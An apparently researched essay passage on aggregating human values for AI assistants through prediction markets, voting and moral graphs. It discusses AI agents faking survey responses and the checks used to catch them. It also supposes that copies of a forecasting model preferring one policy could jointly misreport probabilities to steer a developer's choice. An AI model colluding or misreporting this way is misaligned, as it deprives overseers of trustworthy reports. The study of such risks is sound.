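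*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, gives lower figures of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The agents it caught looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company. Both studies still found large differences between platforms, with Mechanical Turk by far the worst.

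False respondents can change the answer to a question about values. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. If a developer asked such a sample how AI should behave, some of the answers might come from AI.

The agents are also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of agent through the same survey 40 times each. Three used free models on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing per survey beyond electricity. Every kind of agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. For example, one hidden instruction caught all the agents that used free software to control the browser, but none of the fully commercial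 ones. The agents' free-text answers differed the most from people's, and a market that collects only a yes, a no or a probability would not have those answers to help detect agents.

So far, the main protection has been that cheating costs more than it earns. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues never caught an agent built by an expert who knew all their tests, but it cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1. A panel whose verdict settles bets lacks this protection, because someone who sways the verdict can profit from the bets. The earlier panel of 101 had a 92% chance of voting yes. If a trader fills ten of its seats with agents that always vote no, that chance falls to about 61%, so a contract that pays $1 on a no is worth about 39 cents. If the trader can buy a thousand of these contracts at 8 cents each, the expected gain is $310, before subtracting about $62 for ten agents like the expert's.

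Traders already face a similar temptation in ordinary markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall, some of which last only five minutes. It describes signs of manipulation concentrated in Bitcoin, the most heavily traded coin.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to fill many seats. Rilla and colleagues recommend them, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues report that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to rule out launching many agents at once. This is encouraging, but those platforms also differ from Mechanical Turk in other ways, and neither study compared the same platform with and without the checks. Identity checks also can't stop a real person from handing the work to an AI after enrolling.

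Automated traders are less of a problem, because a prediction market needs correct information, whoever supplies it. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models research and trade in real markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes experimental markets in which all the traders are language models. Under a market scoring rule, a second trader who relies on the same model as the first earns nothing, just as if both had read the same study, so the sponsor doesn't pay twice for the same opinion. The market still loses variety if many traders rely on the same model.

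This protection depends on an independent verdict. In the self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues, the last forecast settles the bets. If every participant consults the same model, which gives yes a probability of 0.8, the first to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 19.3 points for certain, however wrong the model is. Someone who controlled an early account and all the later ones could move the price to 0.99, keep it there and collect 63.7 points.

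### Forecasts that change the verdict

Even a single honest-looking forecaster can cause trouble if her forecast affects the event. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximises her expected score by forecasting honestly when she can't influence the event, but that score still depends on how uncertain the event is. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, an honest forecaster expects −69.3 points if the true probability is 0.5, −67.3 if it is 0.6 and −32.5 if it is 0.9, so she would prefer the panel to be predictable.

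Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of a fixed forecast changes in a straight line as the true probability changes. Reporting the true probability earns the highest expected score, and plotting these highest scores against the probability gives a curve that sags between its ends. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies "performative" predictions, which affect their own outcomes and so can move the probability along that curve. The forecaster gains by pushing the probability closer to 0 or 1, and the forecast that scores best is usually no longer accurate once people have reacted to it.

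Suppose that panel members see the forecast r and follow it closely, so that their chance of voting yes becomes 0.1 + 0.8r. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.5, which earns −69.3 points. If the forecaster announces 0.96 instead, the chance of a yes rises to 0.87 and her expected score rises to −46.0. The scoring rule therefore rewards her for changing the panel's verdict and for overstating its probability.

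If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the panel reading it, the developer can hide it until after the vote. Hiding it doesn't help if she acts on the forecast herself. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die.

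The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, but then the forecaster could influence the hospital's choice, as in a decision market. Few hospitals would accept the remedy described earlier, which is to sometimes choose at random.

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one her own score minus the others' average score. Making the outcome more predictable raises everyone's score by the same amount, so nobody gains from it.

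Suppose policy A has a 0.60 chance of success and policy B has a 0.10 chance. If a single forecaster reports both honestly, the developer adopts A and she expects −67.3 points. If she claims that A has only a 0.05 chance, the developer adopts B, and she expects −32.5 points for correctly predicting that B will probably fail. With two forecasters, the developer uses the more favourable forecast for each policy. If one lies about A and the other is honest, the developer still adopts A, and the liar expects to lose 114.5 points to her rival.

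Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the developer picks the option she really prefers, without having to choose randomly or put a value on each outcome. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this if it treats all outcomes alike. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. He tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained to compete became more accurate about all the actions, while a network trained alone learned to steer the choice towards actions that were easier to predict. Competition also undid most of this behaviour in networks that had already learned it. Hudson leaves tests with real-world data and in other more complex environments to future work.

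If both forecasters are copies of one model, they could tell the same lie about A. The developer would then adopt B, and each copy would score zero, the same as if both had been honest. Hudson's proof shows that this is not an equilibrium, because either copy could earn 114.5 points by abandoning the lie while the other kept to it. But a model that prefers policy B for its own reasons, and expects its copy to reason the same way, would lose no points by lying.

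## Whose values would the price express?

Even honest reports leave open whose wishes an assistant should follow. This question doesn't arise in the recursive designs because they begin with a single buyer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the buyer one utility function, which scores each of her possible choices, and assume that everyone in the model has the same prior. Sellers may know far more than the buyer, but their information only helps her do better by her own standards.

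A company that writes one rule for all its users has to decide whose standards to use. Two users could read the same reviews, agree on every probability and still want different rules. Suppose one expects 70 points from telling the family and 40 from keeping quiet, while the other expects 30 and 60. If the company runs the protocol separately for each user, it gets one recommendation to tell and one to keep quiet.

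Adding their scores gives each rule 100 points. Doubling one user's scores would break the tie but wouldn't change her own choices, which depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between her scores. The company therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each person, and it can't get one by reviewing the evidence about notices.

Even a simple average can weigh people unevenly. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that once context matters, a broad class of methods for combining moral preferences violates the weak Pareto principle, the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking should too. The paper treats the result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data.

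An invented example shows how pooling can do this. A lenient rater approves 9 of 10 replies that tell the family and 72 of 90 that keep quiet. A strict rater approves 27 of 90 replies that tell and 2 of 10 that keep quiet. Both raters approve of telling at a higher rate, but the pooled approval rates are 36% for telling and 74% for keeping quiet, because most of the judgements about telling come from the strict rater. If the developer instead averages the two raters' approval rates, telling gets 60% and keeping quiet gets 50%.

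### When an honest vote backfires

The most familiar way to weigh people's values is to give each person one vote. Suppose a panel of five must decide whether an assistant should tell a relative at once, keep quiet, or ask the user whom she fears before telling someone else. Two members want it to tell at once and two want it to keep quiet. The fifth member prefers asking first, then keeping quiet, then telling at once. Ties go to telling at once. If the fifth member votes honestly, the assistant tells at once, which is her last choice. If she votes for keeping quiet, that option wins by three votes to two.

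Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, either one voter always decides the winner or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Traders betting on such a panel would have to forecast tactical votes as well as sincere ones.

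Members have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two options, but someone must first decide which two to put on the ballot. Drawing one ballot at random also gives members no reason to lie, however many options there are, because a ballot only matters if it is drawn, and then it decides the result. But the company would then be letting one person set the rule for every user.

### Charging people for their influence

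Payments offer another way around the theorem. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists developed for choices such as whether to build a bridge, each participant states what every option is worth to her in money. The company adopts the option with the highest total. Each participant then pays for whatever loss her presence caused the others. If vⱼ(x) is the value that participant j states for rule x, and the company adopts x*, participant i pays

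maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*).

What she says can't change the first term, which is the most the others could have had without her. She ends up with her own true value for the adopted rule, plus the values everyone else stated for it, minus that first term. If she is honest, the company chooses the rule that maximizes this total, so she can't gain by lying, whatever the others say.

The theorem doesn't apply to the mechanism because it requires that people could have any preferences over outcomes. An outcome now includes what each person pays, and each person is assumed to prefer paying less and to value a dollar equally whichever rule the company adopts. However, the mechanism also gives every dollar the same weight, whoever offers it.

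Take three participants, one of them wealthy, who honestly state what each rule is worth to them compared with the one they like least.

| Participant | Savings | Tell at once | Ask, then tell | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy participant | $100,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $0 |
| Second participant | $2,000 | $0 | $120 | $200 |
| Third participant | $2,000 | $0 | $160 | $200 |
| Total | | $1,000 | $680 | $400 |

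The company tells relatives at once. The wealthy participant pays $400, because the others would have gained that much from silence, and she gains $600 overall. She offered 1% of her savings, while the other two would each have given up 10% of theirs. A user who has fled her family and has no money would have no influence.

The company could instead give everyone 100 tokens to spend on many such questions. If each participant offers the same share of her tokens as she did of her savings, the result changes.

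| Participant | Tell at once | Ask, then tell | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy participant | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second participant | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Third participant | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 1 | 14.4 | 20 |

The company now keeps quiet, and nobody gives up any tokens because no single participant changed the outcome. But the honesty result depends on a token keeping the same value to its owner, and tokens are only useful for influencing other questions. Someone who cares only about confidentiality would offer all 100, while someone who feels equally strongly about twenty questions would have to divide her tokens among them. So equal budgets are also a rule for how much weight each person gets, though one that is easier to defend than weighting people by wealth.

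Both versions are open to collusion. If the second and third participants in the dollar version each claim that silence is worth $2,000 to them, silence wins. Neither of them pays, because the other's claim alone would have been enough. One person with two accounts could do the same. The company also can't give the wealthy participant's $400 to the other two as compensation, because they would then gain by exaggerating their losses.

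### Betting on the verdict or buying it

Money has a different effect in a prediction market about a panel's verdict. Say the panel has a 20% chance of voting to tell the family, and a wealthy trader who wants that result pushes the price from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, she expects to lose 83.2 points. Whoever moves the price back to 0.2 expects to gain the same amount, so her trade gives better-informed traders an incentive to correct the price.

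The price may still go uncorrected, because a trader who moves it back loses 138.6 points if the panel does vote to tell, and the people who know the panel best may be unable to risk that much. Wealth can then make the forecast less accurate, but it doesn't give anyone an extra vote on the panel.

An inaccurate price does more harm if the developer sends only a sample of cases to the panel and follows the price in the rest. If the panel reviews 5% of cases and bets on the others are void, the wealthy trader's expected loss falls to 4.2 points, which is small given that she can change how the assistant behaves. Larger stakes would raise her expected loss back to its earlier level, but they would also deter people of modest means from betting against her to correct the price.

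The forecast reflects the values of the panel's members. If 90% of a panel of worried parents would tell the family, and 20% of a panel of people who grew up in violent homes would, then 0.9 and 0.2 are accurate prices for the verdict of a randomly chosen member of each panel. A developer who prefers one answer could choose the panel that gives it and still run an honest market. Drawing the members by lot from everyone the rule affects would make this harder, but someone still has to decide whom the rule affects, and whether a user in danger should count for more than a relative who might like to know.

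### Can there be one informed view?

A fairly chosen panel still has to decide what to vote on. If the developer wants informed preferences, she needs to know that there is a fact about what each member would think after hearing everything. Philosophers have argued about this when discussing ideal adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of that person would want for them.

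One difficulty is that the order of the arguments may change her final view. This can't happen to the buyer in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's model once she has read everything, because correct updating gives the same probabilities in any order and her utility function never changes. A real person might give more weight to whatever she heard last. If her support for telling starts at 0.5 and each argument moves her halfway towards its conclusion, she ends at 0.375 when she hears the case for telling first and at 0.625 when she hears it second.

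Another person might stop listening to the other side once she has taken a position. The argument she hears first would then decide which of two stable views she ends up with. In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper version of this worry. Learning vividly what one kind of life is like can change a person so much that she can no longer appreciate another, so there may be no single point of view from which she could compare all the lives she might lead.

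Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay on extrapolated volition. He uses "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways, and he proposes that an AI act only where the extrapolations largely agree. A developer could apply the same test by giving the arguments to different members in different orders. She would follow the verdicts if they matched, and otherwise the assistant would fall back on what the user had asked for. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the market least useful in the cases that trouble people most.

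The developer would also need a separate contract for each reading order. A single price of 0.5 could mean that members remain undecided after reading everything, or that half become certain of one answer and half of the other, depending on what they read first. With separate contracts, both prices would be near 0.5 in the first case. In the second case, one price would be near 1 and the other near 0.

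Other defenders expect the disagreement to disappear. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that claims about what people have reason to do presuppose that fully rational people would come to want the same things. Someone who holds this view can attribute any remaining difference between two panels to a missing fact or a mistake in reasoning. That may be correct, but no finite experiment could refute it, and a developer with two conflicting verdicts would still have to choose between them.

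Peter Railton's 1986 version deals with a different problem. An informed person's wishes may not suit her uninformed self, so he asked what her informed self would want her uninformed self to want. A user who knew that her brother would be kind might be happy for him to receive a notice. The actual user doesn't know this, and could feel betrayed and stop asking the assistant for help. Her informed self would take that into account. A panel could too, if the developer asked its members what the assistant should do for someone who doesn't know what the members have just learned.

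A view can also be stable but mistaken. Members might reach the same verdict in every order because they all assume that people in distress exaggerate. If an ideal adviser by definition has no false beliefs, a mistaken view shows only that the members haven't been idealised far enough, but the developer can't tell when she has given them enough information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about attempts to "launder" preferences by correcting for ignorance and bias. A list of someone's preferences doesn't show what counts as full information, so deciding that requires an outside judgement about what is good for people.

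They would rather record the reasons behind people's choices, so that an AI can distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation. They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, but three of them had already tried one version.

### A map of which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collect values without bets or payments for accuracy. Their method builds what they call a moral graph:

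1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews a participant about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asks what the participant paid attention to in important choices of her own.
2. The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to that matter to her for their own sake. She can ask for changes.
3. The system merges cards that express the same value.
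4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser, and if most agree, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.
5. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, scores the values. If people think A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, the votes for A also help D.

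The cards are more specific than ordinary words for values. Under one card about honesty, an assistant should match its claims to the evidence, while under another it should notice how someone might misread its words. A value counts as wiser than an older one if it clarifies what really mattered in the older one or balances it with something else that matters, but not if it moves to a completely different concern.

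The trial's 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair, even when others had voted a different value wiser. The researchers also ran two studies of 300 people on pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, and the moral graph did better on every legitimacy question they compared.

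They also hoped that the values of people with relevant experience would rank highest without anyone choosing experts in advance. Women who had had or considered an abortion mentioned "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

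The approval figures may reflect how persuasive the stories were, since GPT-4 wrote them to make each move seem like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants equally persuasive stories in which someone moves in the opposite direction.

One interview, which the paper prints in full, also shows how an interviewer can smooth over a disagreement that the company needs to know about. A Christian participant received a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs, and objected that she couldn't encourage people of other faiths to follow theirs. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only its conversations with her, although the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use. She accepted the card for fellow Christians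 only. The paper presents the interview as a success in getting from a slogan to the value behind it.

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and voting because these lose the context of people's values and what people learn from each other. They reject markets because a market usually matches two parties at a time. But a prediction market with an automated market maker can combine many people's forecasts into one price. Such a market could also work alongside their method. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and participants can judge only a few of them. Traders could bet on how a panel would judge the rest, and the panel would then judge a sample of those pairs to settle the bets on them.

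The graph's one clear advantage over a price is that anyone can trace a highly ranked value back to the interviews and votes behind it. But it doesn't avoid the problem of how much weight to give each person. Each arrow depends on a majority, and PageRank gives some votes more influence than others. Klingefjord and colleagues expect real conflicts of power to appear as cycles in the graph. For those cases, they suggest separate models for different people or an ordinary vote.

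### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have so far used simpler methods. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the result. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

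OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

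That figure means little unless we know how often participants agreed with each other. If people split 80 to 20 on every comparison, no single ranking could match their choices more than 80% of the time, and a ranking that reached 80% would still contradict the choices of a fifth of them on each comparison.

OpenAI's staff adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company lists several limits of the exercise, including that participants judged each case without weighing principles against each other, had little time to deliberate, and never saw the final proposals. The exercise therefore measured participants' present preferences and left OpenAI to weigh the principles.

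Many people would object to that arrangement. Anthropic (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, which measured attitudes and didn't set any model's behaviour. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government scored 20%, and independent experts scored highest of the groups reported, at 43%. A company that appoints its own panel would start with little trust, and most people wouldn't trust even a panel of independent experts.
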